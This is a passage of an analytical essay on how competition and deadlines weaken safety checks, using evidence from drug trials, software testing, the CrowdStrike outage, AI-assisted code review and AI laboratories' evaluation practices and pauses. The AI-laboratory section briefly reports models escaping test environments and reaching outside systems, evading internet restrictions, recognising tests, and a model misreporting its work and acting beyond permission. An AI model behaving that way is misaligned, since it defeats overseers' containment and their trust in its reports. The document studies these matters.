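Guedj and Scharfstein's evidence concerns early-stage companies that moved drugs into phase 2 trials too easily, not companies that skipped trials. These companies ran more phase 2 trials than a stricter company would have, which harmed their shareholders and the patients who received drugs with little chance of working. A developer's managers can therefore have a reason to weaken a check even when doing so is bad for the developer.

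### Patents and the length of trials

A company that can't shorten a product's trial can instead develop a different product that needs a shorter one. Budish, Roin and Williams looked for this behavior in cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (2015). A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for it when they discover a drug, long before they can sell it. A drug that takes 5 years to reach the market has about 15 years of protection left, while one that takes 18 years has about 2. This gives companies a reason to prefer drugs with shorter trials, and impatient managers or investors add to the pressure.

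Trials usually take longer when patients live longer, since researchers have to wait to see whether a drug extends their lives. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company funded the 3-year trial in patients with advanced cancer, while the US government's National Cancer Institute funded the 18-year trial in patients with early cancer.

They then matched records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Cancers with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, who had a five-year survival rate of about 10%. Just over 6,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, who had a survival rate of about 70%. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

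Budish and colleagues used blood cancers such as leukaemia to test whether early cancers attract fewer trials because they are scientifically harder to treat or because patients with a good outlook have less need of new drugs. For blood cancers, the FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood cell counts that stand in for survival and are available sooner. If either explanation were right, blood cancers with high survival rates should have had fewer trials than those with low survival rates, but they did not. Blood cancers also had about twice as many trials overall as other cancers with similar survival rates. From this comparison, they roughly estimate that each additional year before a drug can go on sale reduces research investment by 7 to 23%.

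That response could still be good for society, which also benefits from getting treatments sooner. To test this, they compared privately and publicly funded trials. A 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Almost all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known funder were publicly funded. The funder was unknown for about half of all trials, but this would bias the comparison only if the missing data were related to survival rates.

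Budish and colleagues' results show that the length of a check affects what developers build, but they can't separate the effect of patents from the effect of impatience. The results concern which drugs companies choose to test, and do not show that any company cut a required trial short. All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on a surrogate endpoint or on publicly funded trials. US law restores some of the lost time by adding half a year of patent protection for each year in clinical trials, up to a limit. Budish and colleagues consider this a step in the right direction but too small.

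### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

A surrogate endpoint is useful only to the extent that it predicts the outcome it replaces. The evidence from blood cancers is encouraging. Budish and colleagues found that survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers between 1973 and 2003, except where survival had been so short that a surrogate would have saved little time. The additional research that surrogates made possible seems to have produced effective treatments.

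A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another given to the same kind of patient, as has happened in heart failure. Developers often use a blood marker called NT-proBNP, which tends to rise when the heart is under strain. Mann and colleagues report that the marker correctly indicated the benefit of sacubitril/valsartan in one trial. The diabetes drug empagliflozin did not change the marker in two trials, yet larger trials found that it significantly reduced cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions for heart failure. A company that had relied on the marker alone would have abandoned a useful treatment.

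In cancer, surrogate endpoints can also support accelerated approval, in which the FDA lets a company sell a drug on early evidence and expects later trials to confirm the benefit. This changes the incentive to finish testing. Before approval, the company needs a good result to earn anything from the drug, so delay is expensive. Once the drug is on sale, an unfavourable result could take away the company's income from it, so delaying the remaining trials may be profitable.

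Starting the confirmatory trial earlier can reduce this problem. Chen and Zhang explain that companies have traditionally won accelerated approval for cancer drugs with trials that had no comparison group. Under an initiative called Project FrontRunner, the FDA encourages them to use randomised trials instead, and suggests that an early analysis of a single phase 3 trial could support accelerated approval and the final analysis could support regular approval. A company following this plan can't put off starting the confirmatory trial, because the trial has to be well under way before the drug goes on sale, but the company could still be slow to finish it.

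### What carries over to AI

The evidence on the pressures managers face is the easiest to apply to AI. An AI company whose future depends on its next model resembles a biotech company with one drug, and it may be just as reluctant to accept a bad result. Cash reserves could matter in a similar way, since a company that can pay for its next model itself doesn't have to convince investors that the last evaluation went well. But stopping should be easier for an AI company, which can usually retrain a rejected model with the same staff and equipment, whereas a biotech company that abandons its only drug may have to close.

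The effect of patents probably applies much less to AI. Budish and colleagues note that where products are hard to copy, a shorter patent does no damage, although impatience still discourages long projects. AI companies protect their most advanced models largely by keeping the weights secret. Their reason to avoid a long test is that a better model may soon replace the one they are testing. An estimate based on years of delay to a cancer drug can't show how they would respond to a delay of a few weeks.

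A more important difference is legal. A drug company that skips phase 2 still has to pass phase 3 and satisfy the FDA. In all 28 of the failed trials without phase 2 evidence, a later check caught the problem, at the sponsor's expense. An AI developer in the US can generally release a model without any regulator's approval, so if it skips an evaluation, there may be no later check.

The drug studies mostly concern whether treatments work. Companies have strong financial reasons to find that out, yet many continued development despite weak evidence. Safety evaluations of AI models often look for harm to people outside the company. Such harm costs the developer less than a failed phase 3 trial costs a drug company. AI developers could therefore be more tempted to ignore a poor result than the drug companies were, although none of the studies measured this.

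Researchers could study drug companies because the products and measurements stayed fairly constant. A drug in phase 3 is normally the same molecule that patients took in phase 2, and even then serelaxin's early results were misleading. An AI model may change between its evaluation and its release. Tumour shrinkage and survival also mean much the same thing in every company's trials, so Guedj and Scharfstein could detect a low standard from outside the company, and Hu and colleagues could calculate how much accuracy a shorter wait would lose. Evaluations of dangerous AI abilities rarely have known error rates. When a developer halves the length of one, neither the developer nor its critics can usually say how much more likely the evaluation is to miss the danger.

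## Evidence from software development

Software developers can often estimate what a shorter test will miss by tracking how the number of faults they find each day falls. They have had formulas for deciding when to stop testing since about 1980. They can also repair a product after selling it, which changes how much checking is worth doing before release.

### When to stop testing

Okumoto and Goel published the classic formula in 1980. It weighs the cost of further testing against the cost of leaving faults for users to find. As set out by Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, the total cost of releasing at time t is:

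cost = c₁ × m(t) + c₂ × (m(T) − m(t)) + c₃ × t

Here m(t) is the expected number of faults found by time t, and T is the end of the software's life. Fixing a fault costs c₁ before release and c₂ afterwards, and each day of testing costs c₃. In the simplest version, the program starts with a faults and testers find a constant fraction b of the remaining ones each day. The cheapest time to release is then:

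t* = (1/b) × ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

Suppose a program has 100 faults and testers find about 5% of the remaining ones each day. A fault costs 1 to fix before release and 11 afterwards, and a day of testing costs 5. On the first day, testers find about five faults, which saves about 50. The best time to release is day 46, when only ten faults are left and testers find one every two days, so another day of testing would save just the 5 it costs.

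The 11 includes everyone's costs. If the developer pays only 3 of it, for repairs and support, and users lose the other 8 in damaged files and wasted time, the developer will stop much sooner. A higher cost of delay has a similar effect:

| Developer's cost per fault after release | Cost of each day before release | Days of testing | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 46 | 10 |
| 11 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
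| 3 | 5 | 14 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

Stopping on day 14 instead of day 46 saves the developer 81 and costs users 320, assuming that every remaining fault eventually causes trouble. In the last row, the developer does no testing. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) notes that this can happen when testing or delay is very expensive.

Developers don't know in advance how many faults a program has. In 1988, Dalal and Mallows proposed a rule for deciding when to stop testing, based on the number of faults found so far. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) applies the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 faults. If finding a fault before release saves a fifth of the cost of a testing day, the developer should stop after 82 days, with 989 faults found and about 261 left. If it saves the cost of a full day, testing should last about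 twice as long and leave about 50 faults.

Under either formula, the number of faults left at the best stopping point is the daily cost divided by the product of the saving per fault and the daily detection rate. In the worked example this is 5/(10 × 0.05), or 10. This number does not depend on the initial number of faults, so a program that starts with more faults needs more testing but goes on sale with the same number left. Faults in released software are therefore not a sign that anyone skipped a check.

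Even a developer who follows the formula honestly may stop testing too soon. Nagaraju and Fiondella applied it repeatedly to records of 397 faults, as if the results were still coming in, and assumed that a fault would cost $100 if found before release and $15,000 if found later. The formula first recommended release at 30,500 units of time, although in hindsight the cheapest time to release was about 79,400. Releasing at the first recommendation would have cost $2.32 million, about 21% more than the minimum. Waiting until 51,000 would have brought the cost to within 0.3% of the minimum. This is only one data set, but it shows the danger of letting an impatient manager act on the first favourable result.

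### Releasing first and patching later

Patches make software faults cheaper to fix after release. A patch costs about the same to write whether a product has a thousand users or a million, and almost nothing to copy. A carmaker that recalls a faulty model, by contrast, has to pay for work on every car.

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled how the ability to patch software after it ships affects the release date. According to a later version of the paper, a seller has an incentive to release a buggier product early and patch it once the market is larger, because patching is mostly a fixed cost.

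In the model, however, a monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, probably because it can't collect everything that customers would gain from having the product sooner. When two firms compete, the one whose product offers more value always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get it sooner and the firm invests more in patches. Competition also leads to earlier releases in Qi's model of AI companies, but in this software model customers may benefit.

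The result depends on the patch ending the harm at a reasonable cost. A patch can't make stolen medical records secret again, and it does nothing for users who don't install it. August, Dao and Kim give the example of a serious Windows flaw that Microsoft patched on 14 March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware attack struck more than 200,000 unpatched computers in over 150 countries.

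When harm is irreversible, patching can weaken the developer's incentive to test. In the worked example, if patches cut the developer's cost for each fault after release from 3 to 2, while users still lose 8 and testing costs 5 a day, the developer's best choice changes from 14 days of testing to none. The patches reduce only the developer's share of the cost, which was its incentive to test.

### Deadlines and hidden shortcuts

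A release-time formula is useful only if the person choosing the date knows how much testing has been done. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes a team that was late installing software in a new factory. The developers met the deadline by taking a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their role would be less obvious. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

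Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, modelled developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, present the model as a game between two developers. Each has the same chance of getting an unrealistic deadline, and one who gets it can either report a delay or take a shortcut that the manager won't notice. A developer who reports a delay while her colleague appears to be on time suffers a career penalty. If one developer takes a shortcut, both suffer a smaller penalty because poor software damages the company's reputation. If both take shortcuts, the penalty to each is larger than if only one did, but still smaller than the career penalty.

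Suppose a developer expects her colleague to be honest. Reporting a delay hurts her career only if her colleague's deadline was realistic, which has a probability of 1 − p. She does better to report the delay when:

(1 − p) × C < Q₁

If C is 4 and Q₁ is 2, this is true when p is above 50%. When p is 40%, she loses 2.4 on average by reporting a delay and 2 by taking a shortcut. When p is 90%, she loses only 0.4 on average by reporting a delay, because her colleague is probably late too. Austin concluded that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting very tight deadlines, since there is little stigma in being late when everyone is late. He advised them to keep a separate, more generous estimate for planning.

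I doubt this is good advice for safety work, for two reasons. With these penalties, a developer does better by taking shortcuts if the other developer is taking them, however tight the deadlines, so two developers who start out dishonest may stay that way. The threshold also depends on how much developers suffer from poor quality. If most of the harm falls on outsiders and Q₁ is only 0.4, a developer does better by being honest only when more than 90% of deadlines are unrealistic.

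Basten and colleagues tested the model on German students who were finishing a software course. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between abstract options, and in the second, 124 students did short programming tasks. The threshold was 50% in both experiments.

| | 40% of deadlines expected to be unrealistic | 90% of deadlines expected to be unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: honest responses to unrealistic deadlines | 24.6% | 78.7% |
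| Experiment 1: shortcuts as a share of all tasks | 30% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: honest responses to unrealistic deadlines | 42.5% | 60.3% |
| Experiment 2: shortcuts as a share of all tasks | 26% | 36% |

Basten and colleagues took the results as support for Austin and concluded that time pressure helps developers strive for quality. The first experiment fits that conclusion. In the second, students facing an unrealistic deadline were more honest when such deadlines were common. But they faced so many more of these deadlines that they took more shortcuts in total, and the total is the relevant measure for safety.

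Earlier research on time pressure is mixed. Basten and colleagues cite software studies that variously found no effect, a positive effect, or a positive effect that turns negative past a certain point. Studies agree more on which work suffers. DX's *Time Pressure in Software Development* summarises a review in which quality assurance was the phase most often reported as affected, possibly because testing traditionally comes last, when time has run out.

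Splitting a project into shorter rounds can weaken checks, even when nobody intends to cut them, if deadlines become too frequent. According to a summary by BI Norwegian Business School, Van Oorschot, Sengupta and Van Wassenhove (2018) found that as schedule pressure mounts, teams pay less attention to finding errors and take more shortcuts, which create further errors. With too many intermediate deadlines, a team has no time to recover from one before the next. Rounds of two to three months worked best in their study.

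### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside customers' Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows that the company checked its two kinds of update very differently. New versions of the program itself, called the sensor, went through functional tests, stress tests with deliberately introduced faults, and a Windows certification programme. The faulty update was the other kind, which gives the sensor new patterns for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike treats these patterns as configuration data and sends them out separately so that it can respond quickly to new threats. A program called the Content Validator checked each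 pattern, but CrowdStrike did not test every new pattern in the part of the sensor that would read it, and did not release new patterns to a small group of customers first.

The fault dated from February 2024, when a new sensor version added a pattern type with 21 input fields but supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed, because every pattern in the automated tests accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. The new type also passed a stress test, and the first few patterns of that type worked on customers' computers. One of the two patterns sent out on 19 July needed a particular value in the 21st field. The validator passed it because its settings were also based on 21 inputs. Sensors then tried to read a value that did not exist, and the computers crashed.

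CrowdStrike ran its required tests, and the product passed them. The company then mistakenly treated those results as covering new patterns that used the sensor in a way the tests had not. Releasing the update to 1% of the affected computers first, and stopping the rollout there, could have limited the damage to about 80,000 machines.

Releasing patterns quickly did benefit customers, who remain exposed to a new kind of attack until they receive the pattern for it. But CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern, releases it to successively larger groups, and waits between groups to check for problems. Customers can also choose when to receive these updates, and two outside firms are reviewing the sensor's code. Some of the missing protection could be built quickly. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike developed a check that compares the number of fields with the number of inputs. The company's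 account covers the technical causes, so the case doesn't show whether commercial pressure explains why these checks were missing.

The outage also shows the limits of repairing software after release, because a computer that keeps restarting can't reliably download a fix. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that just over 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July.

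### Code written by AI

Code review by colleagues depends on people's time, while AI tools let developers write changes much faster than before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted. The study's data cover 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

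The company reached its target after ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. The number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds, so people did more detailed reviewing in total, but it covered a smaller share of the work. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

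He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Some of the lost human review may therefore have been redundant. But a reversal happens only after someone notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, so they can't rule out these problems. They add that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers.

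The company's target gave managers a reason not to look for these problems. Every merged pull request counted towards it, whether or not anyone had read the code, so it included all the extra output from reducing review but didn't account for the lost protection. A project valuation has a similar flaw if it removes a check but leaves the later success rates unchanged.

Code in open-source AI research has also been getting less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Those with traceable AI use were typically less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, and reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same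 author in the same month. Reviewers there were reviewing all code less, so labelling AI-written code would not have been enough to make them focus on it.

There is some evidence of a modest rise in bugs. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91% and bug counts by 9%. They also completed 21% more tasks, so they may have produced fewer bugs per task. The teams were not randomly chosen, and the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between them.

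Developers disagree about whether people should review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes instructions from the software company StrongDM that its code "must not be reviewed by humans", while other developers insist that a person should decide whether to accept each change. A human reviewer helps only if they have time to read the code, and the same paper warns that overload can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint, argues that people who use AI without checking its output leave the checking to whoever receives it. A developer can therefore benefit by leaving that work to a reviewer in the same company, before any customer is involved.

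### Safety debt

Programmers use the term technical debt for the future work that a quick solution creates. Taking on some debt can be sensible if an early release is valuable and the repair will take little work. *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, a 2026 position paper, applies the idea to frontier AI, defining safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the one it needs.

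The paper gives four reasons why this debt is harder to manage, and each conflicts with an assumption in the release-time models. Capabilities and uses change unpredictably, so a safeguard adequate for one model may be inadequate for the next, whereas the simple formulas assume a fixed program whose faults only decrease. Closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, in which case no patch exists whose cost can be estimated. The harm falls largely on third parties, so the developer bears too little of the cost of a fault. Finally, adversaries and AI systems may exploit the gaps.

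Nobody has yet measured safety debt the way testers count faults, so these remain arguments. The point about adversaries is the hardest to fit into a stopping rule. Okumoto and Goel's formula assigns an average loss to each of the ten faults left on day 46, which is reasonable if users find them by accident. But an attacker will search for the most damaging fault and can use it many times before the developer learns it exists.

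## Evidence from AI laboratories

AI companies publish much less about how they run safety evaluations than drug companies do about their trials, so the evidence comes mostly from the companies' own statements, people who have tested their models, and journalists' unnamed sources. A company document is good evidence when it admits something inconvenient or when a false statement would break the law, but it is much weaker evidence of the company's motives. Readers can judge the position and interests of a named tester, but they have to trust the journalist when the tester is unnamed.

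### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the testing time for its newest models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had only days to examine the newer, more powerful o3. The Financial Times' sources blamed pressure to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI. Chivers (2025) gave a similar account in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, but both articles rely on the Financial Times report. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described similar complaints from outside testers about AI companies in general.

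| Complaint | Effect on the check, if true | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had days for o3, against six months for GPT-4 | Shortened | Unnamed people involved in the testing |
| OpenAI tested checkpoints that it went on training | Weakened | An unnamed former technical employee |
| OpenAI ran its most demanding misuse tests only on older models | Omitted for newer models | The Financial Times, with some support from an OpenAI report |
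| By 2026, some outside testers had days instead of weeks | Shortened | Unnamed testers, with support from a named former METR researcher |
| Outside testers often shared one connection with a usage limit | Weakened | Axios, with support from the same researcher |

None of these complaints describes a company overriding a bad result.

OpenAI said automation had let it balance speed and thoroughness. To cover in five days what testers used to cover in six months, the tests would have to run about 36 times as fast. Computers can manage that when a test consists of thousands of separate questions, but they help less when an expert needs weeks to work out how to draw a hidden ability out of a model. The people who spoke to the newspaper described less thorough testing and too few resources, so they evidently didn't think automation had made up for the lost time. Each may have seen only part of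 the process, however.

OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. If so, the results also apply to the final models, and the complaint about checkpoints is unfounded. OpenAI could show this with fairly little work by repeating a sample of the tests on the released model and publishing both sets of results.

The complaint about misuse tests has the best support. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models for these tests, which means training them further on specialised data to find out how much they could help someone build, say, a biological weapon. This is expensive because it takes custom data and outside experts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o, an older model, and anyone can check this in the report without relying on the newspaper's sources. OpenAI defended its choice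 by saying that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practices and documents them openly, but it did not deny that the newer results were missing.

### Testers who need permission

The 2026 complaints concern outside testers, who are in a weaker position because they can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. Many testers stay anonymous because criticising a company under their own name may lose them access to its next model, so anonymity is a poor reason to dismiss their accounts.

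A usage limit can weaken a safety evaluation as much as a short deadline can. A tester needs 3,000 attempts without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the limit allows only 300 attempts, the tester can rule out only failure rates of about one in 100 or higher.

Some safety checks are also getting weaker, so a developer could learn less from them even if it gave testers as much time as before. The chief executive of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Models have also learned to recognise tests. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, admitted in a draft of its share prospectus that this is "a significant limitation" on its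 ability to assess safety.

Outside evaluators' access has improved at some companies since July. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" inside Anthropic. METR had already spent 11 weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October, but that review mainly measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, not whether a particular model was safe to release. According to Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software developer who is a customer and critic of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

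Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to embedded evaluators. But he writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi, 2026) that neither company has delivered everything that "employee-like" access implies, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. A few organisations therefore have much better access than testers described in July, but they still depend on the developer to grant it.

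### Promises that depend on rivals

Written commitments are easier to study than testing times because anyone can compare one version with the next. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made their commitments easier to relax when competitors press ahead.

Under the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to first confirm that the risks had actually changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI protects few people by withholding help that criminals can get from a rival's model. But the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards, much as one unsafe firm puts pressure on the others in the race models. If every developer adopted it, each could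 relax its rules by citing the last developer that had done so.

Anthropic's safety policy originally committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the next level of capability. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some of the policy's numerical thresholds with qualitative ones. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, responded by lowering Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and again to 1.7 a year later. Version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment. According to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, review by outside experts.

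Anthropic eased its safety restrictions because of competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, on the condition that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The logic is that a company that stops alone gives up its influence, while a less careful rival builds the same system anyway.

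This reasoning also weakens the commitment to stop work after a bad evaluation result when competition is closest. Anthropic removed that commitment but did not remove any tests, so it may run as many evaluations as before. A result is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. That can still happen if managers choose to act on the result, or if the risk reports persuade customers, staff or governments to act.

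Critics have linked the change to Anthropic's rising value. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the commitment was in place when investors valued the company at $4 billion, remained until the valuation reached at least $183 billion, and was gone at $380 billion. This proves little, because if a company's value keeps rising, any later change will coincide with a higher valuation. The funding round at the $380 billion valuation also closed twelve days before the new policy appeared, so the old pledge did not deter those investors, unless they knew Anthropic was about to drop it.

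Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, offers more direct evidence of pressure. He told the Wall Street Journal that safety work at the company is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving, according to The State of AI. He described a general difficulty and did not identify a check that Anthropic had cut.

### Pauses and a cancelled release

Competition does not always override safety checks. In 2026, AI companies stopped profitable work several times, mostly after their models had escaped from test environments and, in some cases, broken into outside systems.

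Those incidents made carelessness riskier for developers. Florida's attorney general, for example, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026). A developer therefore has some reason to care about harm to outsiders and about its rivals' mistakes.

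Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments after its own models reached outside systems during evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* (2026). Suspending a dangerous test protects outsiders, but the developer has skipped a safety check if it releases the model anyway.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some work on its newest models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and containment. A Reuters report carried by The Standard added that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates that run's restart to 28 August. Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, so fast that employees struggled to keep up with the data. If that is right, the earlier checks were weaker than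 their number suggested, because employees can't act on results they don't have time to read. The company paused again in September, after another model got around its internet restrictions.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mowshowitz quotes the interview in his newsletter, thezvi, and praises OpenAI for the decision and for making it public.

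OpenAI's decision not to release a model that misreported its work and exceeded its instructions is the clearest case of an AI company's evaluation stopping a release. A named official gave specific reasons for the decision, and they reflected badly on the company's product. The case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that was dangerous only to people who don't use it. These faults make an assistant a bad product, and customers would soon notice them, so a developer with no concern for outsiders might have made the same choice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision "normal course" and said that the model would not have been good for users.

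On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and its work on alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what people intend. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to these and related projects.

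Amodei described a separate hold on products, in which Anthropic paused the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, did not meet the standard it wanted. It also limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing. The six weeks apply to the training of a later model, although Johnson treats them as a delay to this release.

The release hold is better evidence than GPT-6.1 Astra that a developer will sometimes give up sales to protect outsiders. Honest customers gain little from a better misuse classifier, and some are worse off when it blocks a harmless request. The benefits of the pretraining delay were more mixed, because stolen weights could hurt the public but are also Anthropic's most valuable property. Even a purely selfish company would have reason to protect them.

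| Decision | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some work on new models for two weeks, and the largest planned training run until 28 August | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra, and plans to reuse the same base model |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of some new models, and full internal use of one | Updates to its Mythos and Fable models |
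| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for the next model | Sales of current models, and other research and development |

### What the pauses cost

None of these decisions stopped a company from selling its existing products. The companies gave up what their next models would have earned, and none has published a figure for that.

OpenAI's August pause probably cost little in sales, since it still began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost more, but its predecessor had been out for less than a month. OpenAI also hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later versions, so not all of the original training would be wasted. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that releases had become so frequent that OpenAI could skip one without much harm. Skipping did help a competitor, because Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had just come out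 and was, in his view, the stronger model.

The cost of Anthropic's six-week delay depends on whether its later models are delayed too. If a model would have sold evenly for six months before something better replaced it on a fixed date, a six-week delay loses about 23% of its sales. If Anthropic's later models all slip by six weeks as well, each one keeps its full time on sale. The company then loses mainly whatever its rivals gain and the value lost by being paid later, which is only about 1.2% of the payoff at a discount rate of 11% a year.

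Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. He also said that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos from February to June 2026.

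Computing contracts add to the cost of any pause, because a developer with large fixed contracts can't save much money by training less. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks. A six-week delay would not add that much to Anthropic's costs, because the company can use the same machines to serve customers or run other research.

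In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The delays he describes fit that claim. But a chief executive who wants credit for restraint has a reason to overstate what the company gave up, and the lost lead can only be estimated because it depends on what would have happened without the delays.

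### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public share sale, which had to describe the company's risks. It disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the company's warning that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue. Anthropic also said that its directors' duty to the public may conflict with investors' financial interests.

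In the earlier draft, Anthropic explained that a safety check can delay its income. Wang and Soni reported that, by Anthropic's account, new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent" to staying at the frontier. The company called safety work "resource-intensive", said that its returns were unclear, and said that it competes with computing power and staff for limited funds.

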